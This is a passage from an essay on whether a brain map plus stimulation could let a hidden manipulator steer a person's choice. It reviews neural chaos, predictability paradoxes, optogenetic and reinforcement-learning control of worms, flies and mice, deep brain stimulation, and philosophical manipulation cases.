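Suppose errors grow exponentially at an invented rate of 10 per second, and the predictor tolerates an error as large as the quantity being measured (Δ = 1). If he measures to one part in a thousand, his prediction lasts 0.69 seconds. Measuring a thousand times more precisely, to one part in a million, only doubles that to 1.38 seconds. To predict a full minute, he would have to measure to about one part in 10²⁶¹.

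This is an engineering difficulty, because a perfect measurement has no error to grow. It is unusual, though, in that any improvement short of perfection helps so little. If chance plays a part in what neurons do, even a perfect measurement won't be enough.

### One extra spike

In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding* (2010), London, Roth and colleagues looked for this kind of growth in the part of a rat's cortex that receives touch signals from the whiskers. Recording from living rats, they found that one extra spike in one neuron produces about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. If each of those produced another 28, there would be 784 at the next stage and about 22,000 at the one after, though no real network could keep this up for long. A single spike detectably raised the firing rate of nearby neurons. London and colleagues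 calculated that the amplification makes a neuron's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts for reasons unrelated to anything the animal senses.

If that is right, a manipulator who gets one spike wrong will soon be wrong about many others. But the rat's brain has to work despite the same noise. London and colleagues conclude that the cortex probably relies mainly on how often neurons fire, not on exactly when they fire. The manipulator may therefore be able to ignore the details that are hardest to predict. In the model network of *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network*, a little added noise noticeably shifted the spikes but hardly changed the answer that researchers could decode from them. Thirty times as much noise changed the firing pattern greatly but increased the error only modestly.

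Later work has made the amplification less certain. Neuroscience News' *Keeping the Excitement Under Control* reports a 2018 study in which James Poulet and colleagues found that an intact, active network dampens the effect of a single spike. Theorists have also found that amplification depends on how they model a neuron. The networks in *Dynamical Entropy Production in Spiking Neuron Networks in the Balanced State* (2010) were robustly chaotic. Those in *Reservoirs of Stability* (2011) used leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, as the fly models do, and small errors died away at every firing rate and connection strength tested. A missing spike is a larger disturbance and can still put such a network on a different course.

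Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, connect these results to how abruptly a neuron begins its spike. In their models, spikes that begin gradually produce constant instability involving many neurons, while spikes that begin abruptly produce long, nearly stable periods with short bursts of chaos, each involving only a few cells. Abrupt spikes also sharply reduced the overall amount of chaos in a model of a piece of cortex with 77,169 neurons and about 285 million synapses. They think real cortical neurons spike abruptly enough to have this effect, and conjecture that this makes them easier to control.

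In their simpler networks, changing the abruptness could turn chaos into stability while firing rates and irregularity stayed almost the same. A manipulator therefore couldn't use the connectome or ordinary statistics of the brain's activity to work out how long his predictions will last. Even a chaotic network is more predictable at some times than at others. *Chaos and reliability in balanced spiking networks with temporal drive* (2012) describes model neurons that respond to an outside signal with spells of precise, repeatable firing.

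None of this gives a value of r for a decision. If the woman has wanted to move for years, her sister could probably predict the sale months ahead without measuring her brain. But if she is evenly torn, a small difference in her brain might determine whether she sells.

### What no map of her brain contains

Some of the apparent noise in a brain comes from events outside it that nobody recorded. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) studied neurons in the whisker area of mice while tracking each touch. More than 70 percent of the spikes came within milliseconds of the start of a touch. The response varied less from one touch to the next than random firing would, and often by as little as is theoretically possible.

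This is encouraging for anyone who wants to predict a brain, but it also means they need to know when the whisker will touch something. A map of the mouse's brain doesn't include the object in front of the mouse. Likewise, even the full physical state of the woman's brain doesn't include her sister's phone call or a buyer's offer. To predict those, the manipulator would have to model her surroundings, including other people and their brains.

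He could reduce the problem by controlling what reaches her senses. He could also test each input on the emulation in thousands of simulated afternoons, some with a phone call and some without, and choose one that works in nearly all of them. These tests would protect him against events he had thought of, and perhaps against others that affect her in similar ways.

### Measuring and correcting

Feedback is a better way to deal with unpredictability. If a manipulator can measure the woman's brain and intervene repeatedly, each prediction only has to hold until his next correction, not until the sale.

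Let x be how far her brain has strayed from the course he wants, and suppose that every deviation doubles at each step:

x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t)

Here u(t) is his correction. If he starts her off with an error of 0.001 and leaves her alone, the deviation passes 1 after ten steps and 1,000 after twenty. If he instead measures x to within 0.001 at every step and sets u(t) to minus twice his reading, only twice the measurement error remains. The deviation therefore stays within 0.002 for as long as he continues. If a phone call adds 0.1, he removes it at the next step.

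Feedback also explains why Minnick and colleagues' simulated fly could cope with a rotated starting position when it used its senses but not when it replayed recorded commands. Experimenters already use feedback to steer living worms, measuring and correcting as they go.

The manipulator needs continuous access to her brain until she has signed, through instruments that can both read and change it. The instruments also have to be fast, because in the example a correction that arrives ten steps late can leave a deviation of about 2 instead of 0.002. If Engelken and colleagues are right about the cortex, he might have little to do for long periods but would have to react very quickly during the bursts. Once he loses the connection, errors grow as before. The equipment also gives her more opportunities to discover him.

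Feedback doesn't always require a connectome or access to neurons. An estate agent who watches a client's face and changes the subject when she frowns is also measuring and correcting. His measurements are much cruder and his influence is much weaker, so he can steer her only roughly.

### The woman who does the opposite

A prediction can also fail because the subject hears it. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) describe a case where even someone with unlimited knowledge and computing power could not make a correct prediction.

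Suppose that on Monday the manipulator has to show the woman a card that says either "sell" or "keep", and she will make her choice on Friday. She is contrary and always does the opposite of what the card says. Write 1 for "sell" and 0 for "keep", with P for the prediction and A for her action. The prediction is correct only if

P = A

but her contrariness ensures that

A = 1 − P

Together these give P = 1 − P, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies. Whether the prediction on the card is "sell" or "keep", she does the opposite with the house.

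Her contrariness doesn't require free will or even a mind. A simple program can print 1 when it reads 0 and 0 when it reads 1. Her choice is still predictable. If the manipulator's rule is to show "keep" whenever he can't find a correct answer, anyone who knows the rule can work out that she will sell. He can work it out too, but he can't put "sell" on the card without making it false, and knowing more about her brain wouldn't help him.

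Some philosophers have thought that the result depends on whether the predictor or the agent calculates faster, since a fast enough predictor could keep revising his answer until she had no time left to react. Rummens and Cuypers reply that this is waiting for the action instead of predicting it. The Monday deadline rules out such last-minute revisions.

This logical difficulty prevents the manipulator only from announcing a correct prediction. Someone who always does the opposite of what is predicted is very easy to control once another person knows it. If he wants her to sell, he can show her a card marked "keep".

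Real people react less mechanically. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that a person may accept some predictions about herself and defy others, for instance when she learns that the predictor is trying to manipulate her. Her reaction could still be fully determined, but a manipulator who relied on the false card would also have to keep her from learning why he showed it.

### Announcements that can come true

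In his 1928 thesis, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of an economy are generally impossible, because people react to them. But correct announcements are often possible when the forecast is about a quantity. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed this for market prices, and Herbert Simon showed it in the same year for election polls. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, writes their idea as

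p = R(P)

where P is the announced value, p is the value that results, and R describes how people react. A correct announcement is a fixed point, a value P* for which R(P*) = P*.

Suppose the manipulator tells the woman the lowest price she will accept for her house, in thousands of pounds, and she reacts against high figures:

p = 450 − P/2

If he announces that her lowest price is 400, she will accept 250. If he says 200, she will hold out for 350. But if he says 300, her lowest price is 300, so the announcement is correct even though she heard it and reacted to it.

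A fixed point must exist if the reaction is continuous (has no jumps) and stays within the range of possible announcements. Suppose the price must be between 0 and 600. If he announces 0, the actual price can't be lower than the announcement, and if he announces 600, it can't be higher. Because the reaction has no jumps, the two must be equal for some announcement in that range. The contrary woman has no fixed point because her answer jumps from one choice to the other.

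Even when a correct announcement exists, the forecaster has to know R to find it, including how far people believe him, as Palacio-Vera points out. If the woman only half believes the manipulator and reacts half as strongly, her price becomes 450 − P/4, and the correct announcement moves from 300 to 360. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist in an otherwise well-behaved economy unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

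A forecaster who can choose his forecasts at random can be right on average, even about people whose reactions change abruptly with the forecast. Suppose a woman repeatedly faces the same kind of choice, and says yes whenever she hears that the chance of a yes is below 50 percent and no otherwise. No single forecast is correct, because she will always do the opposite of what it suggests. But if the forecaster tosses a coin each time to decide whether to announce 49 or 51 percent, she will say yes about half the time, which matches his average forecast. Someone who treats 49 and 51 percent as practically the same will see no error in his record.

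In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that forecasters can always find predictions that are right on average in this way, and efficiently for many standard kinds of test. He also proves that such predictions may explain none of the variation in what people do. In the example, the forecaster's record looks good, but a listener who trusts his figures learns almost nothing about her next answer. Perdomo adds that a forecaster can sometimes be more accurate by steering people's behaviour, which is also what a manipulator wants to do.

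### Does she have to believe it?

The British brain scientist Donald MacKay argued that a person is never logically obliged to accept a prediction of what she will choose, even if her brain works like a machine. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970), he contrasts such a prediction with the forecast of an eclipse. Anyone who accepts the astronomers' data and theory is committed to accepting the date they calculate, because the eclipse will happen whatever people think about it. He calls this unconditional assent.

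Suppose a scientist shows the woman a complete description of her brain, from which it follows that she will sell. If she believes the description, her brain changes, because what she believes depends partly on the state of her brain. The description was accurate before she read it but is now out of date. The scientist could instead write a description that allows for the effect of her believing it. That description will be accurate only if she believes it, so she makes no mistake by rejecting it. Whether each description is accurate therefore depends on whether she believes it. MacKay concludes that her choice is open from her point of view, even if onlookers can correctly predict it.

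One objection is that a change in her brain need not change what she does. If she would sell the house whether or not she read the prediction, "you will sell" remains true when she believes it, even though the detailed description of her neurons does not. MacKay's argument is strongest when her choice depends on what she believes about the prediction.

Rummens and Cuypers object to the idea of truth behind MacKay's argument. On their reading, he counts a prediction as true only if it would remain true whether or not the agent heard and believed it. By that standard, no statement about a future human action is true or false. But if the scientist writes "she will sell" on a piece of paper and locks it in a drawer, and she then sells, it seems clear that what he wrote was true.

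They also doubt that this kind of unpredictability has much to do with freedom. The program that prints the opposite digit is unpredictable in this way, but it isn't free. And a man may freely help his neighbour mend a shed even though everyone, including him, knew he would.

MacKay's argument concerns only what the woman ought to believe. He accepts that outsiders may be able to predict her choices, and a manipulator doesn't need her to agree with the prediction.

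### A manipulator who stays hidden

Rummens and Cuypers explain the paradox by distinguishing an external predictor, who stands outside the universe and doesn't affect it, from an embedded predictor, who is part of it. In a deterministic universe, the initial state U fixes both the embedded predictor's announcement and the agent's action:

P = g(U)

A = h(U)

To be right, he also needs P = A. But the first two equations already determine P and A, and nothing guarantees that they match. An external predictor's prediction affects nothing, so he can set it equal to A.

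Every real manipulator is embedded in the world he predicts, but he can still make correct predictions. An astronomer who calculates Jupiter's position is also part of the universe, but his calculation has no noticeable effect on the planet. In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens (2022) notes that an embedded predictor can hold a correct prediction about a contrary agent, as long as he doesn't reveal it. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) goes further and denies that the paradox has any bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable.

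Unlike the astronomer, the hidden manipulator has to influence what he predicts. But he can test his planned input on the emulation first and see how it reacts. The woman never hears his prediction, so she can't react to it. If the input might make her suspicious, the emulation should become suspicious too, provided it receives the same evidence. So neither the paradox of the contrary agent nor MacKay's argument prevents him from succeeding. Events outside her brain and the growth of errors still limit him, and feedback can reduce those limits only while he has access.

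Rummens warns that someone who uses a secret prediction in dealing with another person may give it away. But discovering it wouldn't necessarily make the woman unpredictable. If she learns that someone wants her to sell and resolves to keep the house whatever happens, a good emulation will predict that. The manipulator will know what she is going to do, but may no longer be able to change it without altering her resolution or bypassing her reasons altogether.

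The manipulator faces a logical difficulty again if the woman's choice depends on his calculation. According to Rummens and Cuypers, the philosopher Michael Scriven described a version of the paradox in which the predictor doesn't announce his prediction, but the agent has the same information and can work it out for herself. If the woman had her own copy of the manipulator's emulation and data, she could calculate which choice he expected and make the other one. To predict her, his emulation would have to include her running the emulation, which would have to include her running it again, and so on.

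She could also protect herself with much less equipment by tossing a coin and acting on the result. The manipulator might correctly predict that she would do this, but he couldn't work out from a map of her brain how the coin would land.

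## What has been done to living nervous systems

The reductionist's sixth claim is that the manipulator can deliver his input to the right cells at the right time. Biologists have long stimulated living nervous systems, so there is evidence on this claim. How much a successful experiment proves depends on what the experimenters specified beforehand, how much of the wiring they knew, how often the method worked, and how much of the behaviour they left to the animal.

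### Aiming light at a moving worm

Most of the precise experiments use optogenetics, in which experimenters give chosen neurons a gene for a light-sensitive protein and can then excite or silence them with light of the right colour. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, biologists first did this in the worm in 2005, nineteen years after White and colleagues published its wiring.

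The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is transparent, so light reaches its neurons easily, but its movement makes them hard to target. Leifer, Fang-Yen and colleagues (2011), in *Optogenetic Manipulation Of Neural Activity In Freely Moving Caenorhabditis elegans*, built a system that films a swimming worm, locates the target cells, and uses an array of tiny mirrors to direct a laser at them. Each cycle takes about 20 milliseconds, and the light lands within about 30 micrometres of its target on a body a millimetre long.

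Researchers moved a thin stripe of light along 14 worms and saw 13 egg-laying events, tightly clustered around the moment when the stripe crossed the neurons that drive the egg-laying muscles. Light on the front or rear touch neurons made a worm move away, as it does when gently touched there. Silencing a class of motor neurons along the belly locked the worm in its current posture. *Monoaminergic Orchestration of Motor Programs in a Complex C. elegans Behavior* reports a similar experiment, in which exciting the DD motor neurons made a worm bend deeply towards its belly, while silencing them made it bend towards its back.

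These are all single movements that worms already make, and some weaken with repeated stimulation. When Leifer and colleagues stimulated one type of touch neuron once a minute for 40 minutes, the worm responded less and less. Its responses faded faster when the researchers alternated between two types.

Kocabas, Shen and colleagues (2012), in *Controlling Interneuron Activity in Caenorhabditis Elegans to Evoke Chemotactic Behaviour*, wanted to control a worm's whole route. They started from the wiring diagram, in which most of the neurons that sense smells and temperature connect to at least one of just three pairs of neurons, and concentrated on one of these pairs, AIY. A crawling worm swings its head from side to side. When they excited AIY only while the head was bent to one side, the worm gradually turned that way. Exciting AIY steadily made the worm reverse less often but didn't make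 it turn.

The team then tried to lead worms with a fixed pattern of light that grew brighter in one direction, but the worms didn't follow it. AIY lies about 150 micrometres behind the tip of the nose, so it reached each point about a second after the nose did, and by then the head had swung elsewhere. When a computer set the brightness according to the position of the nose, 94 percent of the worms moved up the gradient, and they kept following the gradient when the team suddenly rotated it. The wiring diagram had helped the team choose the neurons, but they had to find the timing by experiment.

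Harvard University's *controlling behavior remotely* (2012) quotes Sharad Ramanathan, who led this work, on understanding simple nervous systems "to the point of completely controlling them".

### A learning algorithm at the light switch

Twelve years later, in *Discovering neural policies to drive behaviour by integrating deep reinforcement learning agents*, Li, Kreiman and Ramanathan gave control of the light to an algorithm. They put one worm at a time in an arena four centimetres across. A camera took three pictures a second, and software used them to measure the worm's position relative to a target and the angles of its head and body. The algorithm used the last five seconds of these measurements to decide whether a lamp should be on. The lamp lit the whole arena, so the worm's genes determined which neurons responded.

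Li and colleagues gave the algorithm no information about what those neurons do. It learned from five hours of recordings of worms under a randomly flashing light, with a reward for movement towards the target. Algorithms that learn video games can need thousands of hours of practice, usually in simulation, but there was no adequate simulation of the worm's nervous system. Single training runs were also unreliable, so they trained 20 or 30 copies of the algorithm and averaged their decisions.

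The researchers tested six strains of worm, each with different light-sensitive neurons, using ten worms for each condition. In five strains, worms that an algorithm guided with light got closer to the target within ten minutes than worms given no light or random flashes. In the strain with light-sensitive AIY neurons, the average closest approach was 0.28 centimetres, about as good as with a steering rule that human experts had devised. In a strain whose entire nervous system could be silenced, the algorithm used a burst of movement that follows freezing. It found no way to guide the sixth strain, in which light excited motor neurons in the nerve cord. Success in five of six strains overstates how well the method works, because the researchers had picked strains that responded to light in an initial screen.

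What the algorithm learned for one set of neurons could be counterproductive for another. The version trained on AIY tended to drive worms away from the target when it controlled a light-sensitive smell neuron instead.

The researchers also tested what happens when the algorithm guides a worm to the wrong place. They put food half a centimetre from the target and left the algorithm running, so that it kept steering the worm back to the target. Eight of ten worms in the AIY strain left the target and reached the food, compared with none of ten unguided worms. Li and colleagues report the same figure for the smell-neuron strain, although their statistics fit six out of ten better. Since the algorithm often missed its target by a few millimetres, one or two of these worms may have come across the food by chance. When the target was a centimetre or more from the food, guidance no longer helped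 significantly.

In another test, the researchers set the target at the food and scattered 12 pieces of paper in the way. Among the AIY worms, 11 of 20 reached the food with guidance and none of 20 without it. In the smell-neuron strain, 13 of 20 reached it with guidance and 2 of 20 without. Obstacles were new to the algorithm, and the worms got round them by themselves.

Li and colleagues therefore chose the destination and left the worm to crawl, get around obstacles and cover the last few millimetres on its own. In Harvard Magazine's *Computational Control of a Living Brain?* (2024), Li describes the algorithm's role as "more like GPS" than mind control, and in an account for Harvard MCB the team says that it only wanted to guide the animals. However, a worm's ability to override the guidance depends on which neurons the light affects, and a worm whose motor neurons Leifer and colleagues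 had silenced could not have gone to the food.

### The same pulse at a different moment

A worm's response to stimulation also depends on what it is doing. Kumar, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Inhibitory feedback from the motor circuit gates mechanosensory processing in Caenorhabditis elegans*, recorded more than 97,000 responses to light. Exciting the touch neurons with light often made a worm reverse if it was crawling forwards, but was much less likely to do so if it had just begun to turn. A turn lasts less than two seconds, so a manipulator who ignored turns would get inconsistent results from the same input, even within seconds.

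The researchers found two ways round this. Exciting a neuron called AVA, which lies further along the path to the muscles, made worms reverse whether or not they were turning. Exciting the touch neurons while silencing three types of neuron involved in turning restored the usual response. A follow-up, *An inhibitory acetylcholine receptor gates context dependent mechanosensory processing in C. elegans*, traces the effect to two receptors in a single type of neuron. Acetylcholine inhibits this neuron, which a wiring diagram would not have shown.

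Even when experimenters control for all this, they get probabilities rather than certain outcomes. Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *A high-throughput method to deliver targeted optogenetic stimulation to moving C. elegans*, stimulated the front and rear touch neurons together more than 43,000 times, at various strengths, and measured how each combination changed the chance of a sprint forwards. A probability may be enough for a manipulator who can try repeatedly, but it may not be enough for one who needs a particular worm to move at a particular moment.

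### Letters traced by a simulated worm

The most ambitious recent proposal for steering worms hasn't yet been tried on a living one. In *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics*, Cohen and Dunkel (2026) fitted a model to less than ten minutes of recordings of posture and the activity of 12 neurons in freely moving worms. The model switches between four kinds of movement: forwards, backwards, and turns towards the belly or the back. It predicted the sequence of movements fairly well in a recording it hadn't been fitted to.

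Cohen and Dunkel then ran the model in reverse, starting from a path for the simulated worm to follow. A program works out which sequence of movements would keep the worm closest to that path, and then which neural activity usually goes with those movements. After the worm moves a little, the program plans again from the new position. Cohen and Dunkel got the simulated worm to trace the shapes of letters this way.

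The simulation assumes that producing the activity would produce the movement. But the recordings only show the activity of the 12 neurons while a worm turns, so they don't establish that this activity causes the turn. Some of these neurons might be like Dennett's locust neurons, whose firing has no effect on flight. Cohen and Dunkel offer their patterns as guidance for future experiments with light, which could settle whether producing the activity makes a worm turn.

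They also made little use of the connectome. They note that the worm's wiring is well known, but each experiment records only some of its neurons, so they treated the 12 neurons as independent of each other once the type of movement is known.

### Commands to a fly

The fly's brain controls its legs and wings through roughly 1,300 descending neurons, which run to the nerve cord. In 2005, Susana Lima and Gero Miesenböck used light to activate the giant fibre system, which made flies jump and beat their wings, even headless ones. In *Optogenetic dissection of descending behavioral control in Drosophila* (2018), Jessica Cande, Shigehiro Namiki and colleagues activated many types of descending neuron in freely moving flies and found that most types produced a stereotyped action. Several types often produced similar actions, and the result often depended on what the fly had been doing just before.

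These experiments all came years before the fly's connectome. The experimenters chose which neurons to activate and observed what the animal did, whereas a manipulator starts with a desired action and must find the neurons that produce it. But once experimenters have a list of neurons and the actions they produce, they can look up the neuron for any action on the list.

The connectome later helped to explain why some of these commands work. In *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control* (2024), Jonas Braun, Femke Hurtak and colleagues found that some neurons that seemed to command an action alone recruit many other descending neurons in the brain. They cut these connections by removing the flies' heads, which left the ends of the neurons alive in the nerve cord. Light could still make the headless flies walk backwards, but not forwards. The researchers used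 the wiring to predict which other commands would still work without the head, and their tests largely confirmed the predictions. This is about as close as anyone has come to using a whole-brain map to predict the effect of a stimulation, though they predicted which commands depend on other descending neurons, not how to produce a new behaviour.

### What a few cells can do in a mouse

Researchers have influenced the choices of mice by stimulating very few neurons. In *Controlling Visually Guided Behavior by Holographic Recalling of Cortical Ensembles* (2019), Luis Carrillo-Reid, Shuting Han and colleagues trained thirsty mice to lick a spout when they saw stripes moving in one direction and not to lick when the stripes moved in another. They recorded neurons in the visual cortex and identified groups that fired together when a mouse saw the stripes that meant "lick". Then they used light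 to activate just two cells that tended to set off the rest of the group. This improved the mice's performance and could make them lick when there were no stripes on the screen. Activating cells unrelated to the task made performance worse.

James Marshel and colleagues reported a similar result that year in *Cortical layer–specific critical dynamics triggering perception*. They stimulated around 20 cells, sometimes fewer, that responded most strongly to stripes of a particular orientation. Many other cells tuned to the same orientation also became active, and mice responded as though they had seen the stripes.

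The minimum number of cells needed probably depends on how the experimenters choose them. Henry Dalgleish and colleagues (2020) trained mice to report any activation of cells in the part of the cortex that serves the whiskers. In *How many neurons are sufficient for perception of cortical activity?*, they put the minimum at about 14 cells and found that activating more than about 37 made little further difference. Two may have been enough for Carrillo-Reid and colleagues because they had looked for cells that activate others.

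None of these researchers had a connectome of the mouse they were stimulating. They chose cells by watching them respond. The results are encouraging for a manipulator because they suggest that a brain can complete a pattern from a small part of it, so he wouldn't have to impose the entire pattern. But the researchers had trained the mice to connect certain stripes with licking and water, so the stimulation supplied a signal for a choice the mice already knew how to make.

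### Fear of a harmless box

An artificial memory seems closer to what the surgeon wanted to do to Tom. In *Creating a False Memory in the Hippocampus* (2013), Steve Ramirez, Xu Liu and colleagues used mice whose neurons made a light-sensitive protein when active, unless a drug in the food blocked it. They took a mouse off the drug and let it explore a harmless box, A, so that the cells in its hippocampus that were active there made the protein. Later they put the mouse in a different box, B, and gave it mild electric shocks while using light to reactivate those cells.

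Back in box A, where nothing bad had ever happened to them, the mice froze in fear more than control mice did. They didn't freeze more in a third box, so the fear was specific to A. They also avoided a place that resembled A when they had a choice. But they remembered the real shocks in B less well than usual, as if the two memories had competed. The method failed when the researchers labelled cells in a neighbouring part of the hippocampus.

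Ramirez and colleagues didn't have to know how the mouse's brain represents a box, because the mouse had already formed that representation and the labelling picked out the cells involved. The shocks supplied the fear. The experiment only connected two things the mouse had experienced. Unlike Tom, the mouse had no beliefs that contradicted the new association, apart from its memory of a quiet time in the box.

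Gisella Vetere and colleagues went further in *Memory formation in the absence of experience* (2019), using neither a smell nor a shock. Each type of smell receptor in a mouse's nose sends signals to its own small cluster of connections in the brain. The researchers used light to activate a cluster that responds to acetophenone, a chemical that smells of cherries or almonds, while stimulating pathways that signal either reward or something unpleasant. Although the mice had never smelled acetophenone before, they later sought it out or avoided it, depending on which pathway the researchers had stimulated.

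This is probably the best example of someone putting a chosen attitude into a brain. It depended on detailed knowledge of one small part of the wiring, and the attitude was the simplest kind, attraction or aversion to one smell. Nobody knows of a similar cluster of neurons for a decision to sell a house.

### Predicting what stimulation will do

If researchers could predict the effects of stimulation in a mouse's cortex, they would depend less on trial and error. In *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues tested two kinds of model on mice that had learned to lick for water after feeling a touch on a whisker. They fitted the models, each with 1,500 neurons, to recordings from six areas of the cortex. They then used each model to predict how silencing one area for a short time would change the chance of licking, without having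 fitted it to any trials with silencing.

One was an ordinary artificial network, and the other had some biological rules built in. In the second, each neuron either excited all its targets or inhibited all of them, and inhibitory neurons reached only cells in their own area. The ordinary network matched normal activity better, but it was worse at predicting the effects of silencing, with an average error of 21 percentage points, compared with 16 for the other. The researchers had already found a much larger difference on artificial data, where the error was 48.5 points for the ordinary network and 7 for the other.

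Two simple rules about connections therefore improved the predictions without a connectome. An error of 16 points is still large for controlling a particular lick. Sourmpis and colleagues also used their model's slopes, as in gradient descent, to choose a few dozen neurons whose stimulation would make a simulated mouse move its jaw more or less. It worked, but the simulated mouse was another network fitted to the same recordings, so the test provides little evidence of how well the method would work if the model had left out something important about real brains.

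### Electrodes in people

Deep brain stimulation is the main way doctors control activity deep in human brains over months and years. A surgeon implants a thin lead with several metal contacts, and a battery under the skin sends pulses through it, typically more than 100 a second. Philip Starr and colleagues (2025) followed 191 people with Parkinson's disease in *Five-Year Outcomes From Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus for Parkinson Disease*. When patients were off medication, their movement problems were 51 percent less severe after a year of stimulation than before surgery, and 36 percent less severe after five years.

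Finding the right settings is mostly trial and error. A lead with four contacts, tried at 30 currents, five pulse lengths and ten pulse rates, has 6,000 settings even if only one contact is active at a time. Testing each for ten minutes would take 1,000 hours. So a neurologist starts from settings that usually work, raises the current until symptoms improve, and looks for the level at which side effects begin. Li, who watched some of these sessions, told Harvard Magazine that much of the information they produce is lost once the neurologist has seen it. She suggests that an algorithm like the one that steered the worms could use that information to tailor the treatment.

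Some newer devices use feedback, measuring a rhythm in the patient's brain that tends to accompany stiffness or slowness and adjusting the current in response. US regulators approved one for Parkinson's disease in February 2025. In a blinded trial published in 2024, Carina Oehrn and colleagues compared feedback with constant stimulation in four patients who were already doing fairly well. Feedback roughly halved the time the patients spent with their most troublesome symptom. Four patients are too few to show how well feedback would work in general, but the result fits the argument that a controller who can measure and correct doesn't need to predict as exactly.

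Changing moods has proved harder. In a trial that Paul Holtzheimer and colleagues reported in 2017, 90 people with severe depression had electrodes implanted, and 60 of them had the electrodes switched on for the first six months. Of those 60, 20 percent improved substantially, compared with 17 percent of the other 30. In 2023, Sankaraleengam Alagapan and colleagues reported that nine of ten patients had improved after 24 weeks of stimulation that targeted particular nerve fibres in each patient's brain. Better targeting may explain the difference, but the later study had no comparison group, and depression often improves when patients expect treatment to help.

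None of these treatments is meant to produce a particular decision, but stimulation can change how people decide. In *Hold Your Horses* (2007), Michael Frank and colleagues asked people with Parkinson's disease to choose between symbols after learning how likely each was to bring a reward. People usually slow down when two options are almost equally good. Patients with their stimulators on did not slow down, and tended to choose faster. A manipulator might therefore be able to hurry someone's decision about an offer, but that decision could equally be a refusal.

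### What the maps have contributed

Much of the useful control so far has come without a full map. Doctors treat Parkinson's disease without a connectome of the patient, and researchers made mice lick, or made them fear a box, without a connectome of the mouse. They worked from general anatomy and recordings, or used the animal's own activity to label the cells, and they relied on the brain to turn a crude input into an organised response.

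The worm, by contrast, was mapped long before anyone could steer it. For decades its map was the only one of a whole nervous system, but steering had to wait for light-sensitive proteins, and Li and colleagues succeeded by learning from the worm's behaviour. The map helped Kocabas and colleagues choose the neuron AIY, and it helped other researchers predict the effect of killing the neuron PDB, but neither group could read an effective pattern of stimulation from it.

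This comparison is somewhat biased against maps, because experimenters have mostly chosen behaviours that are easy to evoke, for which a map may be unnecessary. A map might matter much more for behaviours that no single type of neuron triggers, but nobody has had both a complete map and good measurements of cell properties for long enough to find out. The reductionist therefore has no example of a connectome that was sufficient for manipulation, though the experiments so far don't show that one would be useless.

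### From a worm to a human brain

The first engineering obstacle is the number of cells. The first brain implant that Neuralink put into a patient, in 2024, had 1,024 electrodes. A human brain has 100 billion neurons by Seung's figure, so it would need about 98 million of these devices to have one electrode for each neuron. An electrode also affects more than one cell. A cubic millimetre of human cortex that researchers mapped in 2024 contained about 16,000 neurons, and current from a deep brain electrode typically spreads further than a millimetre.

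Light can target single cells, but brain tissue scatters it. The methods used on mice work well to a depth of a millimetre at most, while the human cortex is two to four millimetres thick and the basal ganglia lie several centimetres down. Neurons also need an added gene to make them respond to light. In 2021, José-Alain Sahel and colleagues reported doing this to cells in the eye of a blind man, who could then locate objects on a table while wearing special goggles. Doing the same throughout a brain would require getting the gene into billions of cells in the right places.

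Timing adds to the difficulty. The worm systems took 20 to 25 milliseconds to find and illuminate a target, but a spike lasts about one millisecond. The manipulator would have to send 10¹⁴ bits a second to tell each of 100 billion neurons every millisecond whether to fire. If the cortex relies mainly on firing rates, as London and colleagues think, the manipulator could update the instructions far less often.

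He would also have to avoid injuring her. In a 2016 study of mice, Kaspar Podgorski and Gayathri Ranganathan found that continuous laser power above about 250 milliwatts caused lasting damage to the cortex. If each cell needed five milliwatts, he could safely light only 50 cells continuously, and lighting a million would take five kilowatts. He could reach more cells with brief flashes or with proteins that need less light. Implanting electrodes for electrical stimulation occasionally causes bleeding in the brain, and surgeons who stimulate the exposed cortex sometimes set off a seizure.

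A manipulator who needed only a few cells could avoid most of these problems if he knew which ones. To learn that from a connectome, he would need the woman's own, and electron microscopy can provide it only by cutting her brain into slices. Experimenters who use a worm or fly connectome can map one animal and stimulate another of the same species. But nobody else has the woman's memories or her reasons for keeping the house, so he would have to find a way to map her brain while she was alive.

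## What successful manipulation would show about the agent

If the manipulator has the map, the measurements and the instruments, he may find an input that works, and on Friday the woman signs away her house. Her signature can come about in at least four ways, which differ in who is acting, although the reductionist would say that the manipulator has made her behave in a way he chose.

### Four ways to get a signature

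The crudest way to manipulate someone is to cause a movement. Moore (2024), in *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*, imagines a scientist who fixes a device to a man's arm. When she presses a button, his muscles contract and his finger pulls the trigger of a gun. He has no wish to shoot anyone, and the scientist is using him as a tool. Moving the device to his motor neurons makes no important difference. A manipulator who moves the woman's hand to sign the contract has likewise signed it himself.

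He could instead prompt an action. Suppose the woman has worried about her stairs for years, and he stimulates her brain so that she vividly remembers nearly falling down them. That afternoon she rings an estate agent. Her call is an action, and she makes it for a reason she already had. He made her call only in the sense that a friend would have by mentioning the stairs.

A more ambitious manipulator would produce a decision through the woman's own deliberation. Just before she considers whether to sell her house, he presses a button that makes money matter more to her than usual and her garden matter less. She weighs both sides and decides to sell, though she would still turn down a bad offer. Without the button she would have kept the house. This comes closest to what the reductionist promised, because the original woman apparently makes the decision and the manipulator determines which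 one she makes.

Finally, he could rewrite her values. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes such a case, included in De Marco and Cyr's (2024) survey, *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, a team of psychologists leaves her memories intact but replaces her values with those of Chuck, who enjoys killing people. She wakes with a surprising desire to kill her neighbour George. On reflection, she finds that the desire fits everything she now cares about, and she kills him that afternoon.

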